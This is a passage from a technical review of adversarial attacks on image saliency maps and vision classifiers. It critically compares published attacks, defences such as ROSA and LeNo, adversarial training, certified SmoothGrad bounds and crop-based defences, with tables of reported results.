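If each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. FGSM works because small effects add up in this same way, and their sum grows with the number of pixels. But the gradient changes by the same factor at every pixel, so the rescaled map doesn't change. The perturbation also changes the score. A single unit therefore explains why the gradient can change so much, but not why the map can change while the prediction stays the same.

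That takes at least two units. In a network with one hidden layer, $S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x)$, each unit $j$ adds its own pattern of weights $w_j$ to the map:

$$\nabla S = \sum_j v_j\, g'(w_j\cdot x)\, w_j, \qquad H\delta = \sum_j v_j\, g''(w_j\cdot x)\,(w_j\cdot\delta)\, w_j.$$

The score changes fastest along the gradient, which combines all the patterns. If the patterns are perpendicular to each other, as Ghorbani and colleagues assume, the gradient changes fastest along a single pattern, that of the unit with the largest value of $|v_j\, g''(w_j \cdot x)|\,\|w_j\|^2$. The two directions then coincide only if no other unit contributes to the gradient.

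They also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the directions were roughly perpendicular. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and two directions picked at random in a space of that size are usually within about two degrees of perpendicular, so this result is not very surprising. It suggests that the two directions are unrelated, which is enough for the attacker.

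Maps of CIFAR-10 images were also harder to move than maps of ImageNet photographs, as expected from the argument about pixel count. But the two tests used different networks, so image size may not fully explain the difference.

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) also blame geometry in the title of their paper, *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. Their attack manipulates the map while penalising any change in the prediction, according to *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025).

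### Would a smoother network help?

If curvature causes the problem, reducing it should help. Many networks use ReLU, whose graph is two straight lines meeting at zero, so their score is made of flat pieces joined at creases. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at a crease, so a small step across a crease can change the map abruptly.

The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere, so it gives an attacker no direction to follow when trying to change the saliency map. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed their perturbations on a copy of the network that used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The perturbed images also changed the saliency maps of the original network.

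A defender could make the same replacement and compute the map from the smooth copy. Softplus with sharpness $\beta$ is $\log(1+e^{\beta z})/\beta$. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 and never changes faster than $\beta/4$, so halving $\beta$ halves the greatest curvature that any one unit can add. But the map then describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

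Retraining the network with softplus avoids this mismatch. Ghorbani and colleagues did this with their CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy remained at 73%, which suggests that a network can be smoothed without losing accuracy. However, they retrained it to measure angles and did not report whether its maps were harder to attack.

They also proposed keeping each layer's weights small during training to limit how fast the gradient can change. They call the supporting calculation suggestive rather than conclusive, and one of its steps is wrong in general. That step assumes that the product of two functions is no steeper than the product of their maximum slopes. The function $z$ has a slope of 1 everywhere, but the slope of $z^2$ grows without limit. The calculation therefore doesn't guarantee anything, though the proposal may still be sensible.

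### Attackers who don't know the weights

Ghorbani and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, while Pesce and colleagues assumed one who sees only the predictions and saliency maps that the classifier supplies. Their attack takes a single step, blending faint details from a photograph of the classifier's second-choice class into the original image.

Pesce and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet photographs. They measured the change in a map as the total absolute difference between the original and perturbed maps, divided by the total of the original. The table gives results at one moderate attack strength, with Gaussian noise at the same settings for comparison. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT over several reference images. The last two columns give the average change in the classifier's confidence, in percentage points.

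| Classifier and map | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradient map | 61.3% | 52.2% | 2.50 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16, gradient map | 75.4% | 40.7% | 1.76 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.41 | 0.46 |

The attack changed the transformer's maps almost twice as much as noise did. It changed the ResNet's maps only slightly more than noise did, and at some weaker settings it changed them less.

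At the same settings, noise also changed the prediction less than the attack did, so that comparison overstates the attack's advantage over noise. Stronger noise that changed the ResNet's confidence by 2.50 points, the same as the attack, changed its gradient map by 68.1%, more than the attack did. On the transformer, noise that changed confidence by 1.72 points changed the gradient map by 75.0%, almost exactly as much as the attack did. Noise that strong may be easier to see, but at equal settings the noisy images were closer to the originals than the attacked images were.

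If a map became twice as strong everywhere, this measure would count it as a 100% change, even though the map still highlighted the same places. Ghorbani and colleagues avoided this weakness by rescaling their maps.

Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that attackers can produce arbitrary maps with negligible changes to the prediction. The truck example supports this for an attacker who knows the weights. An attacker with access only to the outputs can disturb a map, but Pesce and colleagues don't show that such an attacker can choose the resulting map.

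### Attacking a separate saliency model

A separate saliency model outputs only a map, so an attacker with access to the model can change the map much as they would change a classifier's label.

Che and colleagues tested twelve variants of deep networks that predict fixations. One version of their attack pushes the map towards that of a different photograph, and another pushes it away from the original map in any direction. Both versions work on the output of an intermediate layer, so the attacker needs only the layers up to that point. In one of their examples, no colour value changed by more than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 18 brightness levels.

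They compared the maps with where people had actually looked, using the correlation coefficient (CC) and similarity (SIM):

| Score across the twelve variants | Clean image | Pushed towards another photograph's map | Pushed away from the original map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.70 to 0.81 | 0.27 to 0.42 | −0.47 to −0.16 |
| SIM | 0.69 to 0.77 | 0.43 to 0.53 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

A negative CC means that the map tends to be high where people did not look. The better scores in the middle column don't make the attack less dangerous. Because human gaze is biased toward the center, a map for the wrong photograph should still partly match the map for the right one. It also looks like an ordinary gaze map, which would make it harder to notice.

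These perturbations caused only a slight drop when they were computed on a different network, even if the two networks were variants of the same design. Keeping the saliency model secret should therefore give some protection against them.

Salient object detectors are less reassuring. Li, Li and Yu (2019), in *ROSA*, computed perturbations on one detector, DSS, with a limit of 20 brightness levels, and tested them on eight. They used the F-measure, which combines the share of marked pixels that belong to the object with the share of the object that the map marks. Four of the results show the pattern:

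| Detector | F-measure, clean | F-measure, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| DSS | 87.1% | 51.1% |
| DCL | 86.8% | 56.8% |
| RFCN | 87.7% | 75.4% |
| MDF | 82.1% | 81.0% |

DCL has a similar structure to DSS and was harmed almost as much. Che and colleagues may have found weaker transfer because they attacked intermediate layers, whose features differ more between networks than the final map does. This is only a guess, because the networks and the task also differed.

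MDF and two other older detectors hardly changed. They divide the picture into segments and score each one separately, instead of producing the whole map in one pass. Li and colleagues suggest that gradients from different segments conflict when they reach the same pixel, which would make these detectors hard to attack, but they never computed an attack on a segment-based detector. Their result shows only that such detectors resist perturbations made for DSS.

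With a limit of 25 levels and a DSS trained on more images, the F-measure fell to 0.7%. The average error per pixel was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. A blank map would be wrong only where the object is, so an error this large means the attack had almost inverted the map, marking the background as the object.

### Defending a salient object detector

Che and colleagues noticed that an adversarial perturbation stops working if someone shuffles its rows or columns. They dismissed this as a defence because shuffling an attacked image would also scramble the picture. ROSA shuffles on a smaller scale, dividing the image into small segments of similar colour and randomly rearranging the pixels within each one. This breaks up the fine pattern of the perturbation but preserves the edges between segments.

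The detector then produces a rough map from the shuffled image, and a restoration step refines it by minimising a penalty with two parts. One part grows as the new map departs from the rough one, and the other grows when nearby pixels of similar colour get different scores. Li and colleagues trained the detector and the restoration step together, using only images that had not been attacked.

When the two parts were tested separately on DSS, the F-measure under attack was 53.9% with restoration alone, 79.1% with shuffling alone, and 82.2% with both. Shuffling provides most of the protection but lowers the score on clean images, where restoration alone scored 91.0% and the full defence 85.8%.

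*LeNo* (Wang, Wan and Tang, 2022) replaces the shuffling with noise added to the output of an early layer. Learned weights set the noise's strength at each position. The noise forms a cross through the middle of the picture, because salient objects are usually near the centre. One channel near the end of the network learns to estimate the noise so that the network can correct for it. Training again uses only clean images.

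| Detector, defence and test set | Clean, undefended | Attacked, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSS with ROSA, HKU-IS | 87.5% | 0.7% | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| GateNet with ROSA, HKU-IS | 94.3% | 31.3% | 92.8% | 55.4% |
| GateNet with LeNo, HKU-IS | 94.3% | 31.3% | 92.8% | 65.4% |
| GateNet with LeNo, DUTS-TE | 89.2% | 20.8% | 86.1% | 50.2% |

The first row uses the attack that Li and colleagues designed, and the others use PGD with a limit of 20 levels. ROSA almost completely restores DSS's performance in the test by ROSA's creators, but it recovers less than half of the loss when Wang and colleagues apply it to GateNet under PGD. LeNo recovers a little more than half on the same images. LeNo adds 0.2 milliseconds to GateNet's processing time of about 40 milliseconds, while ROSA adds about a second.

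These scores probably overstate how much either defence would help against a determined attacker. Wang and colleagues made the attacked images with an undefended GateNet, then tested a version retrained with LeNo. Retraining changes the weights, so the perturbation no longer fits the network exactly. Switching to a different detector with no defence also worked well against these attacks. PiCANet scored 80.8% on the same attacked HKU-IS images, well above GateNet with LeNo, and DCL scored 77.8% on the images that reduced DSS to 0.7%.

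Li and colleagues partly addressed this problem by computing new perturbations on the retrained DSS inside ROSA, and the defended score was still 83.2%. But they computed those perturbations without the shuffling or the restoration step. They argue that shuffling blocks the gradient and so makes the system harder to attack. An adaptive attacker could look for a perturbation that shuffling doesn't destroy, such as making every pixel in a segment slightly brighter by the same amount, which rearranging the pixels wouldn't undo. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report an attack designed against their complete defence.

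## Does training for robustness make saliency maps dependable?

Training for robustness makes saliency maps only partly dependable. Adversarial training, the standard way to harden a classifier, usually makes its gradient maps look cleaner and change less under random noise. There is much less evidence that it makes them better at locating the object. A map can look clean or stay stable under attack and still highlight the wrong place.

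Adversarial training replaces the training images with attacked versions of themselves. For weights $\theta$, images $x$ with labels $y$, and a loss $J$, it solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner part, usually solved with PGD, searches for the perturbation within the limit $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and the two steps alternate throughout training.

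The formula doesn't mention saliency maps, but it does constrain the gradient. If $\epsilon$ is small, the loss is nearly linear within the limit, and the worst perturbation is the one that FGSM finds:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta,x,y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\|_1 .$$

Adversarial training acts much like ordinary training with a penalty on the L1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ of the input gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A gradient map displays a closely related gradient.

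### Why a robust classifier's map resembles the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to explain why robust classifiers have gradient maps in which people can recognise the picture. They define robustness at an image as the Euclidean length of the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class. In other words, it is the distance to the decision boundary. Their measure of resemblance is alignment, where $S$ is the score of the predicted class:

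$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x\cdot\nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|}.$$

For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of $S = z \cdot x$, an image's distance from the decision boundary equals its alignment with the gradient. To change the class, an attacker has to push the score past zero. The score changes fastest along $z$, by $\|z\|$ per unit of distance, so the boundary is $|z\cdot x|/\|z\|$ away. The gradient is $z$ everywhere, so the alignment is also $|z\cdot x|/\|z\|$. For the two-pixel image (3, 4), the weights (4, 3) give 24/5 = 4.8, close to the maximum of 5, which is the length of the image vector. The weights (4, −3) give 0, so the image lies exactly on the boundary.

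Adding a constant $b$ to the score breaks the equality, because the distance becomes $|z\cdot x + b|/\|z\|$ while the alignment stays the same. The bias terms in a ReLU network have a similar effect. On each linear piece of the network, the score equals $x\cdot\nabla S(x)$ plus a contribution from the bias terms, and the larger that contribution is, the less closely distance and alignment are related. The distance also depends on the gap between two class scores, whereas a saliency map usually shows only one class.

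To test the link, Etmann and colleagues made networks robust with double backpropagation instead of adversarial training. Double backpropagation penalises the squared length of the loss gradient. The researchers varied the penalty to produce 16 networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and seven versions of ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness. On MNIST, it rose until about the point where the constant terms began to dominate the scores, then levelled off.

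Within a single ImageNet network, however, the robustness of a photograph's classification did not visibly correlate with the alignment of its saliency map. An aligned map therefore does not indicate that the prediction it explains is hard to attack. Etmann and colleagues suspect that the penalty also made the ImageNet networks more linear, which would explain part of the rise in alignment.

Alignment also does not measure whether a map locates the object. It is highest when the gradient is proportional to the whole image, including the background. If black pixels have the value 0, a map that marks only a black dog on snow has an alignment of 0, while one that marks only the snow has a very high alignment. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that alignment depends on how the image is encoded and warn against equating alignment with interpretability, although they expect the two to rise together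 for most images.

### Why the maps become sparse

A map is sparse if a few pixels hold most of the saliency. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this property to the L1 penalty. Suppose that two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 0.5 in the second, and that a linear classifier has to separate them by a score of 1. Two of the possible solutions are:

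| Weights | Score difference | L1 norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1 | 1.20 | 0.89 |

A penalty on the L1 norm favours the first solution, which ignores the weaker pixel, while a penalty on the Euclidean norm favours the second, which uses both pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm, so the sparse solution is harder to attack.

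Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units that distinguish two classes. Their training objective has three parts: the average loss, the average amount by which an attack of size $\epsilon$ can push the score towards the wrong class, and a weight-decay penalty of strength $\lambda$. The theorem lets the number of training images $n$ and the number of hidden units $m$ grow while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. Their ratio $\lambda/\epsilon$ must approach a positive constant $\alpha$ (not the alignment), and $\epsilon$ must shrink slowly enough that

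$$\frac{\log^{3/2} n}{\epsilon\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\epsilon\sqrt{m}} \to 0.$$

Then, with probability one, some subsequence of the optimal networks converges to a classifier $f$ with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all classifiers that share this lowest loss, $f$ minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the density of the images, and the Barron seminorm $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights must be to represent $f$. The first term is the average L1 norm of the gradient.

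The theorem predicts sparsity only where several classifiers are equally good and the penalty determines which one is learned. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, the labels inside a central square are assigned by coin flip, so many classifiers are equally good there, and parts of the learned boundary run parallel to the axes. The paper also lists cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, among the losses the theorem covers. But cross-entropy is strictly convex, so under the paper's assumptions only one classifier can be best, and the penalty has no effect on which one is learned in the limit as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. At any positive $\epsilon$ the penalty still affects training, so the explanation may well be right, but for ordinary classifiers the support has to come from experiments.

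Those experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Training with a larger $\epsilon$ produced gradients with a smaller L1 norm and more values near zero, though few were exactly zero. A gradient that was merely weaker everywhere would show the same pattern. The more useful measure is Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall strength. For a map $g$ with $d$ cells it is

$$\frac{\sqrt d - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1}.$$

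Hoyer sparsity is 0 for an even map, 1 for a map with all its saliency in one cell, and 0.61 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1). It rose with $\epsilon$ on both datasets. In a two-layer network trained to tell frogs from ships, it was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the objective from the theorem.

In the most convincing test, Lunk and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 against attacks limited by Euclidean length instead of by the change to each colour value. Its Hoyer sparsity did not rise, and it fell as the limit grew. Weight decay alone also had little effect. Both results fit the L1 explanation and are evidence against the idea that any form of robust training makes maps sparse.

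Sparsity doesn't measure position, since shuffling a map's cells leaves its Hoyer score unchanged. Lunk and colleagues also computed maps of a hummingbird photograph for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball". After adversarial training, these maps too were sparser and more structured than the ordinary network's. A clean map can therefore appear even for a class that isn't in the picture.

### Do the maps change less?

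Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, separate two kinds of stability. For input-side stability, they add Gaussian noise to an image without changing the predicted class and compare the maps before and after with SSIM, a score of structural similarity. Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the classifier's scores. Their measure is relative output stability (ROS), for which lower values are better:

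$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\big(M(x)-M(x')\big)/M(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

Here $M$ is the saliency map, division is cell by cell, and $z$ is the list of class scores before the softmax. The variable $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero.

The experiments used Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). The table gives results for gradient maps. The Gini index also measures sparsity and is higher for sparser maps.

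| Dataset and training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under PGD | Gini index | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
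| CIFAR-10, adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets and improved input-side stability, but it worsened relative output stability (ROS). On ImageNette, whose full-sized photographs are closest to ordinary use, it lowered clean accuracy by more than 25 points and made the maps only very slightly sparser.

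Bhusal and colleagues take the worse ROS to mean that the maps fluctuate even when the classifier's scores hardly change. The worse ROS may instead have a less worrying cause, which is that ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the scores, and adversarial training is designed to keep the scores steady. For example, if moving to a nearby image changes an ordinary network's map by 20% and its scores by 2, the ratio is 0.1. If the same step changes a robust network's map by only 10% and its scores by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, so the robust network's ROS is twice as bad even though its map changed half as much. ROS also penalizes sparse maps, because it divides by each cell's original value, so a tiny change in a cell near zero counts as a large one.

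As a remedy, Bhusal and colleagues add a smoothing block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each channel with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with learned weights and adds the result to the original activations. This is meant to suppress sharp local changes in the activations before they reach the gradient. Smoothing recovered much of the loss in ROS on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10, and it did not match the ordinary network on any of the three datasets. It also further improved input-side stability, most clearly on ImageNette.

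Other filters gave uneven results. On ImageNette, a mean filter lowered the gradient map's ROS to 2.52, better than the ordinary network's. But on Fashion-MNIST, the same filter worsened the ROS of integrated gradients from 9.19 to 10.18. The filter seems to need testing for each combination of dataset and map.

In a study of 65 graduate students with computer vision experience, participants rated the smoothed maps highest. Their average agreement that the map was sufficient to understand the decision was 2.08 out of 5 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Their average trust in the classification was 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. The study used Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, on which the two robust networks misclassify about twice as many unperturbed images as the ordinary one. The students therefore put more trust in the classifiers that are less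 accurate on unperturbed images, which is a good reason not to treat a clean-looking map as evidence of a correct prediction.

Random noise is also a much weaker test than an attack aimed at the map itself. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, report that standard adversarial training did not make maps robust. This need not conflict with the better SSIM scores, which come from tests with random noise.

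### Does training on saliency make a classifier robust?

The reverse claim is that a classifier trained to use the right region of an image will be harder to fool. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* combines the two kinds of training in a method called EGAT. One part of its loss keeps the predictions and Grad-CAM maps similar before and after a PGD attack. Another pulls the Grad-CAM map towards a guide that marks the region the network should use. A third uses mixup, which blends pairs of training images from the same class, and penalizes wrong predictions and mismatched maps on the blends.

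The guide is a greyscale copy of the photograph. This removes the need for hand-drawn outlines, but it treats brighter areas as more important, so snow would again be rated above a black dog standing on it.

The paper tests a ResNet-50 on four collections of everyday photographs and on wildlife pictures from cameras at four locations. It also removes parts of the loss one at a time, which allows a direct test of the reverse claim. These are the accuracies under a PGD attack for seven of the eight test sets:

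| Test set | Ordinary training | Guide, no adversarial part | Adversarial part, no guide | Both (EGAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 4.2% | 11.3% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| SUN09 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| VOC2007 | 13.0% | 17.2% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| Location 38 | 9.8% | 36.2% | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| Location 43 | 16.4% | 18.9% | 49.6% | 48.3% |
| Location 46 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| Location 100 | 12.1% | 26.6% | 62.4% | 55.3% |

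The adversarial part provides nearly all of the robustness. Adding the guide to it helped slightly at Location 38 and on the eighth set, Caltech101 (from 97.3% to 98.2%). It made no difference on LabelMe and lowered accuracy on the other five sets. The guide without the adversarial part did better than ordinary training, and much better at Location 38, but mixup may account for some of that gain.

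The version without the guide is still trained to keep the Grad-CAM map steady under attack, so the comparison doesn't test whether keeping the map steady helps. It does count against directing a network to particular parts of an image, at least with a greyscale guide. SGDrop, which hides the most salient features during training, was also inconsistent. Under attack it scored 70.4% on Caltech101, compared with 38.5% for ordinary training, but only 0.5% at Location 100, compared with 12.1%.

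The guide did not reliably make the maps more faithful either. With the guide, removing the highlighted region lowered the probability of the right class further on four of the eight sets, and keeping only that region preserved the probability better on two. In the three photographs shown, EGAT's maps stayed on the animal after a PGD attack. But all the attacks in the paper target the prediction, so the paper doesn't test whether an attacker could deliberately move the map.

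Better guides may be worth the effort for other reasons. With guides labelled by people, accuracy on unperturbed VOC2007 photographs rose from 46.6% to 56.8% for a network trained on a different collection.

### A guaranteed overlap

All of these tests cover a limited number of perturbations, and an attacker may find a more damaging one. Levine and colleagues instead prove a lower limit on how much of a map survives any perturbation up to a given size. Such a proof, called a certificate, requires no special training of the classifier.

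Sparsified SmoothGrad is a modified form of SmoothGrad. For each noisy copy of the image, it sets the highest-scoring cells, for example the top 10%, to 1 and the rest to 0. It then averages the resulting maps, so each cell's value is the share of noisy copies in which that cell was among the highest-scoring. A small perturbation of the image can change this share only by a limited amount, because the noisy copies of the original and of the perturbed image largely overlap.

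Let $h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest value in the averaged map, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, $\rho$ the greatest Euclidean length of the perturbation, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. At least $i$ of the top $K$ cells are certain to remain in the top $K$ if

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(h_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge h_{[2K-i]}.$$

With $K = 100$ and $i = 60$, the condition compares the 60th cell with the 140th. If fewer than 60 of the original top 100 cells remained, more than 40 new cells would have entered. Only 39 cells rank between 101st and 139th, so at least one new cell must have come from 140th place or lower and overtaken one of the original top 60, which the condition rules out. For $\rho = 0.03$, an assumed $\sigma$ of 0.2 and a 60th value of 0.50, the condition requires the 140th value to be at most about 0.38.

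In practice, the average is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, which adds a margin of error. With the 50 copies usual for SmoothGrad, the two values would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too much to be useful. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, each requiring its own gradient, and the resulting guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Even with that many copies, the guaranteed overlap on ImageNet was almost zero for the ordinary averaged gradient, but meaningful for the sparsified map.

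The guarantee limits how much a map can change under very small perturbations, but it doesn't show that the original map was right. In the ImageNet tests, $K$ was 20% of the map and the certified limit $\rho$ was 0.03, with colour values from 0 to 1. The FGSM perturbation that changed a classifier's label from panda to gibbon altered each value by only 0.007, but its Euclidean length over 150,528 values is about 2.7, or 90 times the certified limit. In an image stored with 256 brightness levels, a perturbation within the limit could change at most 58 values, each by one level.

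## Does cropping or lowering resolution weaken an attack?

Cropping or shrinking an attacked image often restores the right label, but mainly when the attacker hasn't planned for it. A perturbation depends on exact pixel positions, and cropping and shrinking move or blend the pixels. An attacker who knows how the image will be cropped or shrunk can account for that when computing the perturbation. If a saliency model chooses the crop, the attacker can also target that choice.

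### Why a crop can undo a perturbation

In *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tested crops of ImageNet images on the classifiers AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. They call a crop a foveation, after the fovea, the small part of the retina with the sharpest vision. The classifier receives only the cropped region, resized to its usual input size.

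Their explanation revises the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that deep networks are nearly linear. If a network's score $f$ were linear everywhere, a perturbation $\epsilon$ would have the same effect with or without the image $x$, so $f(x+\epsilon) - f(x)$ would equal $f(\epsilon)$. Luo and colleagues computed both quantities and found them unrelated. But close to an image with an object that the network recognised, the score did change roughly in proportion to the size of the perturbation. They conclude that the network is locally linear there, with some set of weights $w$. If $T$ is the crop and resize, which is also linear, then

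$$f\big(T(x+\epsilon)\big) \approx w\cdot T(x) + w\cdot T(\epsilon).$$

The first term comes from the clean image and the second from the perturbation. ImageNet photographs show objects at many sizes and positions, so a trained network still recognises an object after a crop. The network isn't trained to respond the same way to a perturbation that has moved or grown, so the second term should shrink.

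In an invented example, a classifier has weights of (3, −1, 3, −1) on a row of four pixels, and the object is a uniform grey of (10, 10, 10, 10). The perturbation (−1, 1, −1, 1) lowers the score from 40 to 32. If a crop shifts everything by one pixel and the patterns continue beyond the row, the object looks the same but the perturbation becomes (1, −1, 1, −1), which raises the score to 48. Shrinking the row by averaging neighbouring pixels would cancel the perturbation.

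The equation is a simplification because a deep network's local weights near the cropped image may differ from those near the original. But Luo and colleagues found that cropping changed the perturbation's effect on the score more than it changed the clean score.

A crop might also help by discarding the perturbation outside it. To test which part of a perturbation does the damage, Luo and colleagues computed one for the whole image and then kept only part of it. Accuracy fell almost as far with only the part inside the hand-drawn box around the object as with the full perturbation, but stayed about 40 percentage points higher with only the background part. The two areas differed in size, and one of the two attacks concentrated its changes on the object, but the pattern also appeared with the other attack, FGSM, which spreads its changes evenly.

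A crop around the object keeps the most harmful part of the perturbation and enlarges it. If the crop still weakens the attack, the change in position and scale is the more likely reason.

### What the crops recovered

For each image, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbation that pushed the true class out of the classifier's top five guesses, using FGSM with adjustable strength and an optimisation method called L-BFGS. The L-BFGS perturbations reduced top-5 accuracy to about 1% or less. Three crops chosen with a saliency map brought accuracy back to 70.8% for AlexNet (compared with 78.4% on whole, unperturbed images), 78.8% for GoogLeNet (87.4%) and 81.6% for VGG (85.4%).

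This is a fairly easy test because the smallest successful perturbation moves the image only just past the decision boundary, so many small changes could move it back. A perturbation of fixed strength is harder to undo. The table gives top-5 accuracy under FGSM with a limit of 5.3 brightness levels, well below the roughly 15 at which Luo and colleagues could see the changes.

| Classifier's input | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG |
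|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, clean | 78.4% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Whole image, attacked | 8.6% | 17.9% | 12.4% |
| Three random crops, attacked | 36.2% | 48.6% | 28.1% |
| Ten standard crops, attacked | 45.2% | 56.7% | 33.2% |
| Three saliency crops, attacked | 49.9% | 61.6% | 48.7% |
| Hand-drawn object box, attacked | 52.3% | 61.3% | 48.7% |

The saliency crops recovered between half and two thirds of the lost accuracy, about as much as the hand-drawn box did. They also beat the same number of random crops by 13 to 21 points. Better positions may not explain all of that difference, because the random crops came from the ten standard ones, which each keep about 79% of the picture. Any tighter saliency crop would also have enlarged the object more. Central crops of matching size would have separated the effect of position from the effect of enlargement.

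SALICON, a model that predicts where people look, supplied the saliency maps. Luo and colleagues apparently ran it on the attacked images, because they remark that its maps were robust to the perturbations, but they don't report how much the maps changed. They attribute the robustness to the attack being designed to change the label and not the map, even though SALICON used the same network architectures as the classifiers. The result is good evidence that a saliency model can guide a crop when the attacker ignores it. It doesn't cover attacks on the saliency model itself, such as those by Che and colleagues.

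### An attacker who plans for the crop

Luo and colleagues also computed perturbations for images cropped to a hand-drawn box around the object. VGG's accuracy on these crops fell from 91.2% to 3.1%, so cropping alone doesn't make a classifier robust. Shifting the crop to include some background raised accuracy to 81.5%. They argue that a defender can always use a different crop from the one the attacker expected.

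But an attacker can prepare for many crops at once. For $N$ possible crops $T_1, \dots, T_N$, the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(\theta,\, T_i(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

In expectation over transformation, the attacker computes the gradient for several crops at each step and uses the average. In the four-pixel example, the gradient of the score is (3, −1, 3, −1) without the shift and (−1, 3, −1, 3) with it. The average is (1, 1, 1, 1), so the attacker darkens every pixel equally. Darkening each by 2 lowers the score from 40 to 32 whether or not the row shifts. The original perturbation achieved the same drop with changes of 1, so random cropping makes the attacker use a larger perturbation but doesn't prevent the attack.

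A known resize is easier because there is nothing to average over. If the matrix $R$ turns the image $x$ into the smaller image $z = Rx$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x J(Rx) = R^{\top}\nabla_z J(z).$$

The attacker computes the gradient on the small image and passes it back through the resize. Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, measured how much difference this makes. They attacked a ResNet-50 with PGD, using the model's own weights and a limit of 8 brightness levels. Its accuracy on full-size images fell to zero.

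| ResNet-50 accuracy | Input of 96 pixels | Input of 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| Attack computed at 224 pixels, then shrunk | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Attack computed on the shrunken image | 0.3% | 0.1% |

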